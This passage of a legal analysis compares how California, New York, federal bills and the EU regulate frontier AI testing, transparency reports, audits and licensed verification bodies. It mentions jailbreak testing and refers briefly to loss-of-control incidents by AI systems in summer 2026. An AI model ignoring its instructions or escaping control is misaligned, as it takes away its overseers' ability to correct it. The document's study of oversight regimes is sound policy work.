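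New York's new office may adopt rules to implement the law, a power California's office lacks, and may consider additional "reporting or publication requirements". It could probably make developers publish their test scores in a common format. A rule prescribing the tests themselves would be harder to defend, because the clause mentions only reporting and publication.

### Minimums set by an agency

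The FRONTIER Act borrows most of California's list but gives the Under Secretary 180 days from enactment to issue "minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks". The Under Secretary must review these every year and could remove an outdated requirement without a vote in Congress. Because a developer must comply with its own framework, any test the regulations require in that framework becomes binding. But the regulations need only "address" each subject on the list, and an Under Secretary who disliked regulation could meet that standard by restating the list.

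Developers must publish frameworks within a year of enactment even if the regulations are late. This avoids the problem that delayed the 2022 cyber reporting law, but until the regulations appear, the duty is hardly stronger than California's.

The text from the U.S. House of Representatives does not clearly tie the minimums to the penalty. Section 3(b) creates the power to set the minimums by regulation. Section 4(a) requires a framework that "satisfies the following requirements", then lists them without mentioning the regulations. The penalty in section 4 applies to a developer that "violates this section". A company whose framework covers every listed subject but falls below a regulatory minimum could therefore argue that it has violated the regulations under section 3(b) but not section 4. A judge would probably reject this argument because it would make the minimums pointless. Adding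 "and the regulations issued under section 3(b)" to section 4(a) would remove the argument.

The federal list also seems to be missing an equivalent of California's third item, which covers how a developer mitigates the risks it finds. The federal list requires information on how the developer reviews "such mitigation" and has a third party assess it, without first requiring information on the mitigation itself. A court could infer this requirement because the federal definition of a framework includes protocols to "mitigate" catastrophic risks, but restoring the missing item would be simpler.

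### The state of the art

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Because the Act refers to the state of the art, the required standard rises as testers invent better methods, without an amendment.

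But the two adjectives can conflict, because a protocol becomes standardized only after many people have used it for some time, and by then the best laboratories may have moved on. A provider accused of using an old test would argue that the test was standardized, and the Commission would cite the rest of the phrase. The dispute would depend on expert evidence about which methods were available on the release date.

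The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) supplies the detail on evaluations for providers that sign it. Signatories run lighter tests at chosen points during development, such as when training reaches a certain amount of computation, and a full assessment at least before placing the model on the market. They must try to draw out the model's capabilities as skilfully as likely misusers could, so a company worried about state-backed hackers cannot rely on a few simple prompts. According to Kodama and Chen, the code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release.

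The code is also the only one of these texts that attaches a consequence to a bad result. For each of the main risks, a signatory defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explains which tiers are acceptable. It must add a safety margin in case its tests missed something. It may proceed with development, release or use only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again.

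The company still makes that decision itself, but it must give the European AI Office detailed reasons, all relevant results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples are useful because they help officials interpret the scores. If a transcript shows that the model stopped after one step and the tester never asked it to try again, a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability being tested.

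A code is easier to revise than a statute. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting recommended regular reviews, such as every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. Two years is a long time in this field, so between reviews the code relies on the phrase "state of the art" to keep its requirements current. Signing the code does not prove compliance with Article 55, and a signatory that followed an outdated example in the code could still be in breach of the Act.

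The code covers internal use of models, but its commitments are harder to enforce there. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act, as amended in July 2026, does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service. A company that keeps a model in its laboratory could therefore argue that its commitments on that model are voluntary. The Commission has stronger powers over models on the market. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the enforcement actions available from 2 August 2026.

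### Testing by the government

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a U.S. Senate bill that would take the choice of test away from developers. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to participate and, on request, hand over materials that may include code, training data and weights. No one could deploy a covered system without complying, and the fine would be at least $1 million a day.

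The department's methods must match or exceed the jailbreaking techniques (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards) that it expects in the real world. Like the European phrase, this standard changes with practice, but it depends on what attackers can do rather than what evaluators usually do.

The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that takes part in the program may deploy its model whatever the results. The program gives the developer a formal report and recommends ways to contain the risks. If government testers got a model to produce a complete recipe for a nerve agent, the developer could release the model the day after receiving their report without breaching this bill. The sponsors say the program is meant to give Congress data for later rules, and the Secretary of Energy must recommend a permanent system of oversight within 360 days.

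Even the duty to take part is vague. The program must "offer" testing, which suggests that developers may decline, but the word "participate" suggests that they may not. The bill also does not specify whether testing must be complete before deployment. A drafter could bar release until the Secretary delivers the report, but would then need to set a deadline so that a short-staffed department could not hold up new models.

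The dates also conflict. The ban has no start date, so it would presumably apply from enactment, but the Secretary has 90 days to set up the program. During those days no developer could participate, and a strict reading would forbid all deployment. The program ends after seven years unless Congress renews it, but the ban has no end date. Limiting the ban to periods when the program is operating would solve both problems.

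Some definitions would also distort the data. The program measures the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", including any "loss-of-control scenario", which covers a system that behaves "contrary to its instruction". A chatbot that writes 300 words when the user asked for 200 qualifies. If Congress later based a pass mark on the rate of such incidents, harmless models would fail along with dangerous ones.

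### The transparency report and its trigger

In California and New York, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model. The report covers basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much third parties took part, and other steps they took under their frameworks. They may publish all this in a model card or system card, the technical document that many companies already release with a model.

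The report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so the public may first learn of a worrying result when the product goes on sale. The summaries cover only assessments that the developer conducted under its own framework, so a developer that commits to few assessments has little to summarize.

The FRONTIER Act extends the risk items to every frontier developer, but this apparently has little effect because the items refer to assessments under "the frontier AI framework at issue", and smaller developers are not required to have one. The bill also adds a useful rule that lets a company postpone the public report when it deploys a model to an intelligence agency under confidentiality obligations, provided it sends the report to the Under Secretary by the time of deployment.

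A report is also due for a "substantially modified" version of an existing model. California does not define the phrase but requires the framework to explain how the developer decides when a modification is substantial, which lets the company set its own trigger. Whether a change looks substantial depends heavily on which earlier version is the baseline. Suppose a developer updates a model twenty times in a year, and each update raises its score on a virology test by 3 percent over the previous version. No single update looks substantial, but together they raise a score of 40 to 72. Comparing each version with the last one the developer reported on would catch the change.

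The federal bill defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes a new risk assessment necessary. Its examples are enabling fine-tuning, releasing weights and adding a feature. The definition covers a company that publishes the weights of a model it previously offered only through a website, which California's wording might miss because the model itself hasn't changed. But it may not cover retraining that makes a chatbot much better at virology, because that changes the model and not how it is deployed. The Under Secretary must write criteria for applying the definition and might treat new skills as a new feature, but regulations cannot broaden a statutory definition very much. The phrase "in such model or in how it is deployed" would cover both cases.

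### False statements

Disclosure is of little use if companies can lie. SB 53 bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and bars large developers from making one about their compliance with their frameworks. New York copied the ban. It applies wherever the company makes the statement, and the state does not have to prove that the company knew it was false. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were also "reasonable under the circumstances".

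The chief executive of a large developer might say on a podcast that the company's model cannot help anyone build a weapon, believing this but not having read an internal test report that found the opposite. The statement would be in good faith but probably not reasonable, because the executive could easily have obtained the report, so California could seek a penalty.

The FRONTIER Act would not apply to the podcast because it covers only statements in transparency reports, and only if the developer "knowingly" makes an inaccurate statement or conveys a false impression. If the executive's sentence appeared in such a report, the government would have to prove that the company knew it was wrong. The testers knew but the executive did not, and a court might hesitate to combine the testers' knowledge with the executive's words.

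The federal clause, unlike California's, omits the word "materially", so it covers even trivial inaccuracies if the company knows about them. A report that rounds 29.6 percent up to 30 is knowingly inaccurate, but the federal good-faith exception protects the company from a lawsuit over it. A deliberate lie can hardly qualify for the exception, because it isn't told in good faith.

Both versions can also cover a statement that is true but misleading. A developer misleads readers about the risk if it publishes an accurate 20 percent success rate from single attempts but omits the 67 percent rate it measured over five attempts.

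### The deployment ban that New York repealed

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger rule. The version of the RAISE Act that AGORA reproduces barred large developers from deploying any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The ban covered even models that only the developer's staff could use, because "deploy" included the developer's own use, apart from activities such as training and evaluation.

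The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) discusses this ban under the heading "Strict Liability". The label is misleading because strict liability does not depend on whether the defendant behaved reasonably. A judge applying the word "unreasonable" would have to weigh the probability and size of the harm against the model's benefits and the cost of better safeguards, much as in an ordinary negligence case. The ban was unusual because it would have let the attorney general sue to stop a deployment before anyone was hurt.

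The main objection was that a company preparing a release could not know what level of risk a judge would later call unreasonable, and a mistake could cost up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The defenders' best answer is that car and drug manufacturers work under similarly worded standards, though they have decades of court decisions to guide them and AI developers have none.

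The 2026 amendment replaced the whole article with California's framework and transparency report requirements and set maximum penalties of $1 million and $3 million. It removed the ban and a separate duty to implement safeguards against unreasonable risk. All that remains is a legislative finding that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". That finding may help a judge interpret the law, but it creates no duty that a company could violate.

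The amendment also removed two rules about testing. Developers no longer have to describe how they test whether someone could make a model more dangerous by modifying it, giving it more computing power or combining it with other software. They also no longer have to keep records detailed enough "for third parties to replicate the testing procedure".

### A weak framework, followed faithfully

Suppose a company large enough to be covered by every text publishes a framework with one paragraph on each required subject. Under the framework, the company will run one 100-question multiple-choice biology quiz before each release and treat a model as dangerous only if it answers every question correctly. The company uses no outside testers. Its new model scores 96, so the company releases it worldwide and publishes the score, but the model can guide a novice through making a toxin that could kill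 hundreds of people.

| Text | Has the company breached its duty to evaluate? |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not. It described its approach and followed it |
| RAISE Act as amended | Only if a paragraph on each subject is not "in detail" |
| Original RAISE Act (repealed) | Very likely. The release created an unreasonable risk |
| FRONTIER Act | Only if the Under Secretary's minimums require better tests |
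| EU AI Act | Yes. A quiz is neither adversarial testing nor the state of the art |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | No, if it took part in the government's program |

California's best case against this company would come under the false-statement clause. The published score is true, but if the company added that its testing "shows the model cannot help make biological weapons", the attorney general could call that claim misleading, and no competent biologist would call it reasonable. A careful company would avoid this risk by publishing only the score.

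Suppose a rival promises three weeks of expert testing, stops after two because the testers have found nothing, and releases a much safer model. California could fine the rival for failing to comply with its own framework. The fine would probably be small, because it depends on the severity of the violation, but the rival's lawyers will still advise it to promise only two weeks next time.

### Building evidence first

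The Carnegie Endowment report argues that SB 53 can produce evidence for later laws. This argument applies well to testing, since nobody yet knows which tests best predict real harm. If developers publish their methods and results, researchers can compare them and lawmakers can later require the methods that worked. SB 53's findings refer to building "a robust and transparent evidence environment", and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that supporters view the law as a first step. A disclosure requirement also lets a company replace a test that is no longer useful as soon as it finds a better one.

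Critics reply that companies that choose their own tests also choose the evidence about their safety. A high score on an easy safety test provides almost no information, and results from different companies are hard to compare if one reports results from single attempts and another from five. SB 53's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law requires no common test, scale or format. It only encourages disclosures that match industry best practice.

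The critics are right about the law as California wrote it, but their objection does not refute the idea of gathering evidence first. New York's abandoned rule on replicable records would have let outsiders with access to the records and the model check a company's results, without the statute having to specify any test. Europe's random samples serve a similar purpose, but they go to officials, not the public. The Hawley-Blumenthal program would produce comparable results by giving different models the same tests, but much of its testing would be classified, so independent researchers could learn little from it.

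Uncertainty about tests is also a poor reason to have no minimum. The European wording shows that a legislature can demand good testing without choosing the test, though it leaves room for some arguments over what "state of the art" means. SB 53 could keep its ten subjects and add a similar minimum by requiring developers to assess each frontier model before deployment "using methods at least as effective as those in general use among frontier developers". Using the weak quiz would then be a breach in California as well. The minimum would still be only as high as the industry's ordinary practice, and it would rise only when several developers improved their tests.

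## How are outside audits written into law?

American legislators have written two kinds of outside audit into bills and laws. In a compliance audit, an outsider checks whether the developer has done what its framework or the law requires. The company with the weak biology quiz would pass a check against its framework, because it promised a quiz and ran one. Someone would have to judge the framework itself to learn that the quiz was a poor test. In an adequacy assessment, an outsider judges whether the developer's safeguards are good enough. Illinois has enacted compliance audits. The FRONTIER Act would require them nationally and add adequacy assessments for very large developers.

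### Does the developer follow the rules?

Governor Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden, the act requires large frontier developers to retain an independent third party each year to audit their compliance with the act and assess their internal controls. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. Dunne (2026) notes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that no other American jurisdiction requires AI labs to have outsiders audit their safety practices.

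Section 4(c) of the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives is similar, but its auditor checks compliance only with the developer's framework. If a lab fails to report an incident, an Illinois auditor should describe the failure, because the act requires reporting. A federal auditor would have to mention it only if the lab had promised in its framework to report incidents.

The required contents of the two reports are otherwise similar, as the list in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) shows. The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The report must also name the audit staff, disclose their conflicts of interest, describe the method and include the lead auditor's signature. "Substantially"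 gives the auditor some latitude. A developer that promised 40 tests and ran 39 might be judged substantially compliant even if it skipped the virology test on its strongest model. The auditor must still describe material deviations, which should reveal the omission even when the overall verdict is favorable.

Both laws require auditors to be competent. The federal wording includes "experience employing or contracting with" experts in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could cite an expert it hired for an earlier job. The firm would still have to show that it was competent to perform the audit at hand, but the bill does not require it to assign an expert to it. Requiring "personnel assigned to the audit" to have the expertise would be safer.

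The FRONTIER Act bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it bars pay that depends on the audit's results. It does not define "financial interest". Shares clearly count, but a $20 million consulting contract might not, even though an auditor who hopes to renew one has a strong reason to be lenient. The ban covers the audit firm's interests but not those of its staff, whose conflicts the audit report only has to disclose. The Assembly committee's summary of the Illinois law includes a similar disclosure rule but no ban on financial ties.

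Under the federal bill, the auditor is entitled to timely access to all reasonably necessary records, systems and staff, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises without taking notes. These rules guard against theft, since an auditor's laptop would be an attractive target, but an auditor who has to read 4,000 pages of test logs without taking notes will not check them well. For adequacy assessments, the same bill requires security rules to be "reasonable" and "narrowly tailored", and requires the assessor to report any material limit on access. The clause on compliance audits lacks that wording.

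Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself, and may do so to protect its "risk-prevention mechanisms". A finding that a safety filter failed in a third of tests is arguably about such a mechanism, so the developer could try to redact it. The Under Secretary would still see the finding, because the developer must send that office an unredacted copy of any publication it redacts. The US Attorney General and the state attorneys general who have opted in could sue over a violation, but have a right only to the redacted version. California's vetoed SB 1047 was stronger on this point. According to its digest on the legislative database Legiplex, the bill provided for annual audits from January 2026 and gave the state attorney general access to the unredacted report on request.

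Neither law's deadline fixes when the first audit must end. A developer meets the federal deadline by retaining an auditor, and its framework is due the same day. If the president signs the bill on 1 March 2027, a company could publish its framework on 1 March 2028 and hire an auditor the same day, before there is any record of compliance to examine. The audit report does not have to state what period it covers, so an audit of the framework's first two weeks might satisfy the clause. A drafter could require the first audit to cover the framework's first twelve months and the auditor to deliver the report within 90 days after that.

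### Licensing someone to judge the safeguards

Independent verification organizations (IVOs), the licensed private bodies in section 5 of the FRONTIER Act, carry out adequacy assessments. According to the Assembly committee, the June discussion draft required every large frontier developer to retain an IVO to judge both its compliance and the adequacy of its safeguards. The July bill requires only very large developers to retain an IVO and lets unlicensed auditors assess compliance. Very large developers need both assessments, and the bill does not expressly forbid them to use one firm for both.

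The Under Secretary has 180 days from enactment to write the licensing rules. An applicant must submit a plan that covers:

- the benchmarks, metrics and methods it will use to assess a developer
- how it will prescribe corrective action and check that the developer has taken it
- how it will keep its methods up to date
- any subcontractors, and the technical qualifications of everyone who will do the work

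Before granting a license, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. "Every element" of its plan must also be adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". No applicant could literally meet this second requirement, because an assessor cannot make a developer fix the weaknesses it finds. A workable version would require that the plan be likely to detect inadequate safeguards.

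The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if the plan is misleading, the IVO departs from it in a way that materially impairs its work, the IVO breaches its duties under section 5 or loses its independence, or new technology makes its methods obsolete. The strictest ground applies when models that the IVO has verified "fail to achieve or have failed to achieve" acceptable mitigation. The IVO then keeps its license only if it shows that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the failure persisted because the developer did not carry out the remedy.

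This punishes an IVO for correcting itself. An IVO might approve a developer's safeguards in January, discover in March that a new jailbreak defeats them, and report this the same day. Even if the developer fixes the problem within a week, the safeguards failed between January and March, and not because the developer disobeyed the IVO. Read literally, the bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke the IVO's license. An IVO facing this has a reason to keep quiet, or to fill each report with so many warnings that it can always point to one later. An exception for errors that an IVO promptly reports and could not reasonably have avoided would solve most of the problem.

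Section 5 requires a very large developer to retain an IVO within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one "with capacity to accept an engagement", or within 90 days after the developer qualifies as very large, whichever is later. The Under Secretary has a deadline for issuing the rules but none for licensing the first IVO, so the duty might never begin. It might also begin too soon for some developers. If the first IVO has room for only one client, its license still starts the one-year period for every very large developer, and those that cannot hire it could end up in breach. The European code of practice handles this better because it makes allowance for a company that has searched for a qualified outside evaluator and found none.

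### One assessment on the calendar

If the president signs the bill on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules are due by 28 August. In this example, the first IVO receives its license on 1 December, and a company that is already very large must retain an IVO by 1 December 2028. The IVO chooses how often to report but must report at least every six months, so its first report could arrive as late as 1 June 2029, more than two years after the signing. In the table, the IVO then finds in August that a new version of the model has a dangerous ability.

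| Latest date in 2029 | Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time | Six months |
| 15 June | The developer tells the IVO what corrective action it has taken or intends to take | 14 days from receiving the report |
| 22 June | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that action is adequate | 7 days from the developer's reply |
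| 1 July | The developer sends the Under Secretary its own report, with the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and redacted copy of the assessment | 30 days from receiving the assessment |
| 10 August, 9 a.m. | The IVO determines that its June finding no longer holds and that the danger is imminent | None |
| 13 August, 9 a.m. | The IVO refers the matter to the Secretary of Commerce | 72 hours from its determination |
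| 17 August | The IVO sends a supplemental report to the developer and the Under Secretary | 7 days from its determination |
| 24 August | The developer replies to the IVO | 7 days |
| 31 August | The IVO gives a new opinion | 7 days |
| 7 September | The developer sends its response and the opinion to the Under Secretary | 21 days from receiving the supplemental report |
| 1 December | The IVO sends its next regular report | Six months |

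The developer cannot see or soften the assessment before the government sees it. The assessor must also examine models that only the developer's staff use. The Under Secretary may order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check an earlier finding.

The step on 15 June is the weak one, because the developer must describe what it will do "to implement the corrective actions", but nothing in section 5 requires it to implement them. A developer could reply on time that it will change nothing. The IVO would call that inadequate on 22 June, the Under Secretary would read the opinion on 1 July, and the developer would arguably have broken no rule. The government's lawyers would answer that a duty to describe implementation makes sense only if the developer implements something. They would have a much easier case if the bill provided that a developer "shall implement each corrective action,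 or an equally effective alternative, by the date stated in the report".

A referral can lead to an emergency order that suspends the use of the model. The 72-hour deadline runs from the IVO's own determination, so a slow or timid IVO can postpone it by continuing to investigate. The deadline would be harder to postpone if the period started at reasonable belief, as it does for developers' incident reports.

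The trigger for a referral is also badly drafted. It requires an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this covers a model with a small yearly chance of causing a disaster, because the risk is already present, so an IVO would have to refer every model whose safeguards it found inadequate. The drafters probably meant a catastrophe that was about to happen, and should have applied "present or impending" to the harm instead of the risk.

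### Can anyone apply the test?

Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. This test can be written as *B* > *p* × *L*, where *B* is the expected benefit in a year, *p* is the yearly probability of a catastrophe and *L* is the loss it would cause.

Suppose a model brings its users $50 billion of benefits a year, and its only catastrophic risk is an engineered disease that would kill a million people. American agencies value preventing one death at around $13 million when weighing regulations, so the loss, *L*, is about $13 trillion. An assessor who puts the yearly probability at 1 in 1,000 gets an expected loss of $13 billion and passes the model, while one who puts it at 1 in 100 gets $130 billion and fails it. The model fails once the probability exceeds about 1 in 260.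 No one has ever used an AI model to cause such an epidemic, so there are no past cases to check the estimates against, and two careful experts could easily differ by a factor of ten.

They could also agree on the risk and disagree about the benefits. If users would get $45 billion of the $50 billion from older models anyway, the new model adds only $5 billion and fails even at a risk of 1 in 1,000. The bill refers to the benefits "of a frontier model" without specifying whether to subtract what people would have had without it. It also doesn't specify whether to count benefits abroad, or those that might follow in ten years if the model speeds up medical research. A developer will want its assessor to count all of them.

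The test has two other faults that better estimates would not fix. First, an extremely dangerous model can pass if it is useful enough. With $500 billion of benefits a year, the hypothetical model could pass despite a 1-in-30 yearly chance of killing a million people, a risk hardly anyone would call acceptable. Second, the test compares totals, so it does not require cheap improvements. A $10 million filter that halved the 1-in-1,000 risk in the first example would save an expected $6.5 billion a year, but the $50 billion model passes without it, so the developer need not install it. A court deciding whether the developer had been careless would consider its failure to install the filter.

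The drafters' choice has some merit. Regulators weigh a new drug's benefits against its side effects, and a rule that allowed no catastrophic risk might ban every powerful model. But drug regulators have trial results for thousands of patients. Airliner designers work to a fixed target, which is that a catastrophic failure should be extremely improbable, or about once in a billion flight hours. A fixed limit for AI would make it unnecessary to argue about benefits, but the IVO would still have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

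The Under Secretary could make the existing test more consistent. The bill calls for regulations that establish minimum requirements for assessments, and these could set the value of a death, the period to consider and the baseline for benefits. The power to order extra assessments would let a second IVO repeat the first one's work. Without such rules, each IVO applies the methods in its own licensed plan, and a developer can hire the one that counts benefits most generously. IVOs would then agree about models that have no safeguards or are plainly harmless, but not about the cases in between, where developers most need an answer.

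### Immunity for the assessor

The FRONTIER Act gives a licensed IVO immunity from suit under federal and state law for losses that result when a catastrophic risk of a model it has assessed materializes. The only exception is a claim for death or serious physical injury that the IVO caused by "willful misconduct".

The bill borrows its definition of willful misconduct from the statute that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of a risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh benefit. Carelessness and recklessness do not qualify. The victim must prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual civil one of more likely than not. The victim also cannot see the IVO's internal documents until the court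 has had the chance to dismiss the case, and so would have to give a convincing account of the IVO's state of mind without them. An IVO that followed the bill and all the Under Secretary's regulations, guidelines and recommendations wins automatically.

The argument for this protection is mostly about insurance. If an IVO earns $5 million a year from a client and there is a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance that a court will hold it liable for $10 billion, its expected liability is $10 million a year, twice its fee. No insurer would cover the whole amount at a price the IVO could pay, so only firms with nothing to lose would enter the business. The developer, not the IVO, also builds and releases the model, so it should usually bear most of the blame.

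But an assessor that cannot be sued for careless work has less reason to take care. Losing its license is a serious penalty for an organization that does nothing else, but a large consulting firm might lose only a minor line of business. The trade groups that opposed an earlier California bill on auditing seem to have shared this concern. In a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations wanted AI auditors to face legal consequences for "misconduct, negligence, if not ethical violations".

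The immunity is also wider than the insurance argument can justify. An IVO might take a bribe to overlook a weakness in a model, and criminals might then use the model to destroy $5 billion of hospital and bank data. If nobody is physically hurt, the hospitals and banks have no claim against the IVO. The bill prohibits IVOs from knowingly making misrepresentations, but the civil penalties in section 5 apply only to developers. Prosecutors could still use the general criminal laws against bribery and lying to the government, but those laws would not compensate the victims.

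In other places the protection may be too narrow. It covers "an IVO" but doesn't mention its employees, so a victim might try to sue the partner who signed the report. A subcontractor "shall stand in the place of" the IVO, but the sentence lists only obligations, not protections. A three-person biology lab that ran one test could therefore have less protection than the IVO that hired it. Compliance auditors under section 4(c) have no immunity, though a stranger who sued one would first have to show that the auditor owed them a duty of care, which is often difficult.

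Capping liability would address the insurance problem with fewer drawbacks. If an IVO were liable for negligence up to ten times its annual fee from the client, the firm in the example could owe up to $50 million, which an insurer might cover. The insurer would then have its own reason to check how carefully the firm worked.

### How California's certifiers became a voluntary register

After the SB 1047 veto, California's legislators wrote independent audits into several other AI bills, including SB 53, though they removed its annual audit before passage. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that under the original bill, the state attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. Each would have submitted a plan for dealing with risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, certified models that met its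 requirements, and withdrawn certificates from those that stopped meeting them. The FRONTIER Act's licensing plans and private assessors closely resemble this scheme. SB 813 first offered developers of certified models a defense against injury claims, and later a weaker form of legal protection.

Nearly all of that had been removed by the time Governor Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The enacted law gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs. The criteria include technical expertise, control of conflicts of interest, and independence from the company being assessed. An IVO may accept market-rate fees from that company but not fees that depend on the outcome. No developer has to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

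Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes AB 1405 as creating a state registry for auditors and the other bill as creating a framework for IVOs. The registry must exist by 1 January 2029, and from then on anyone conducting a "covered AI audit" must register first, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The definition covers any audit of internal controls that are "necessary for compliance with state law". A firm that checks whether a lab follows its SB 53 framework will therefore have to register, even though the lab hired it voluntarily. A firm that only tests whether a model can help make a weapon probably will not, because it examines the model and not the lab's controls. An earlier version, summarized in the California Senate Judiciary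 Committee's *AB 1405*, covered only audits required by state statute. It would not have applied to audits of a frontier developer's framework, because SB 53 does not require them.

That definition causes a problem in SB 813. An IVO must be an "AI auditor", meaning someone who conducts covered audits, which are about compliance. But the purpose of an IVO is to assess risk, so a specialist laboratory that only assesses risk would not seem to qualify. The drafters noticed this and added that the law does not require an IVO to audit legal compliance "in order to register", but that clause concerns registration, not the definition. Defining an IVO as "a person" that the agency designates would have solved the problem.

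### Too few auditors, and too close to their clients

Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. It is unclear who would carry them out. In their letter, the trade groups called the present AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacks standard procedures and enough people for such complex work. The Assembly committee concluded that the main obstacle to earlier bills was a lack of rules on who may audit and by what standards, not a lack of interest in auditing.

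Illinois requires audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards". In financial accounting, the phrase refers to detailed rules that professional bodies have written over decades. Frontier AI has no equivalent, so a developer and the attorney general could each find an expert to support a different view of what is generally accepted. The FRONTIER Act replaces "standards" with "approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods", which describes the state of the field more accurately but is no clearer. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the California bills, arguing that national and international standards were still developing. TechNet, another trade association, told the committee that an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot program in Connecticut could leave companies with several incompatible sets of best practices.

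Waiting for standards is also a problem, because people develop auditing standards largely by auditing. Anthropic argued in 2024 that prototyping a testing regime was the way to learn what it should require, and by June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for mandatory testing by qualified third parties. A firm legal date also gives auditors a reason to hire and train. Illinois left almost 18 months between the governor's signature and the first audits. That seems long enough to prepare to check whether a company ran the tests it promised, which resembles ordinary auditing. Judging whether those tests were good enough requires people who understand frontier models as well as their developers do, and most of them work for the developers.

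Independence is hard to define. The FRONTIER Act requires an IVO to be independent "from the artificial intelligence industry" and leaves the Under Secretary to define that phrase by rule. A strict rule against former lab employees would exclude many of the best candidates, while a lax one would admit people who still own shares in their old employer. An IVO's reliance on its clients' fees is a bigger difficulty. Only a few companies are very large developers, so an IVO with two of them as clients might lose half its income if one left. A developer cannot tie the fee to a favorable report, but the bill does not stop it from dismissing an IVO after an unfavorable one and hiring another.

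Congress could borrow from company law. A business listed on an American stock exchange must announce a change of auditor and disclose certain disagreements with the old one, and the lead audit partner must rotate after five years. The FRONTIER Act could similarly fix an IVO's engagement at three years and let a developer end it early only with the Under Secretary's consent. Anthropic's policy framework, which the committee also quotes, suggests government or pooled funding, so that no evaluator depends on a single developer. The Under Secretary could not easily fund such a pool through the bill's registration fee, which may cover only the cost of registration. For now the bill relies mainly on disclosure and reporting. IVOs must disclose their funding, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, must report each year on how many IVOs exist, whether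 they can meet demand and how independent they are.

### Evaluators whom the state assigns

A California bill would have the state, rather than the developer, choose the evaluator. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act, on 7 December 2026. Her office's *ASSURE Act* (2026) describes it as an expansion of SB 53. Developers would have to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them, and large developers would have "state-assigned embedded evaluators". The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that these orders could suspend a model's training, use or release, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supports the bill.

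SB 53 uses revenue to decide which developers count as large, but AB 1 would cover those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. That would include the earlier example of a lab that spends billions and sells almost nothing. The bill would also require incident reports within 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk, and would extend reporting to loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026. Bauer-Kahan's office argues that it is unclear whether SB 53 required anyone to report those incidents, and that the public knows about them largely because companies chose to disclose them.

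An embedded evaluator could see problems as they arose, while an IVO might first hear of them months later. If the state both assigned evaluators and controlled their pay, they would also have no client to lose. The office's summary covers the assignment but not the pay, and a developer that paid its evaluators directly would keep some influence over them. Close contact can weaken the independence of even public employees. American bank regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, and a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that some of its supervisors had become too deferential to the banks they oversaw. Rotating evaluators among companies would reduce that danger, but each move would replace someone who had learned how a particular lab worked.

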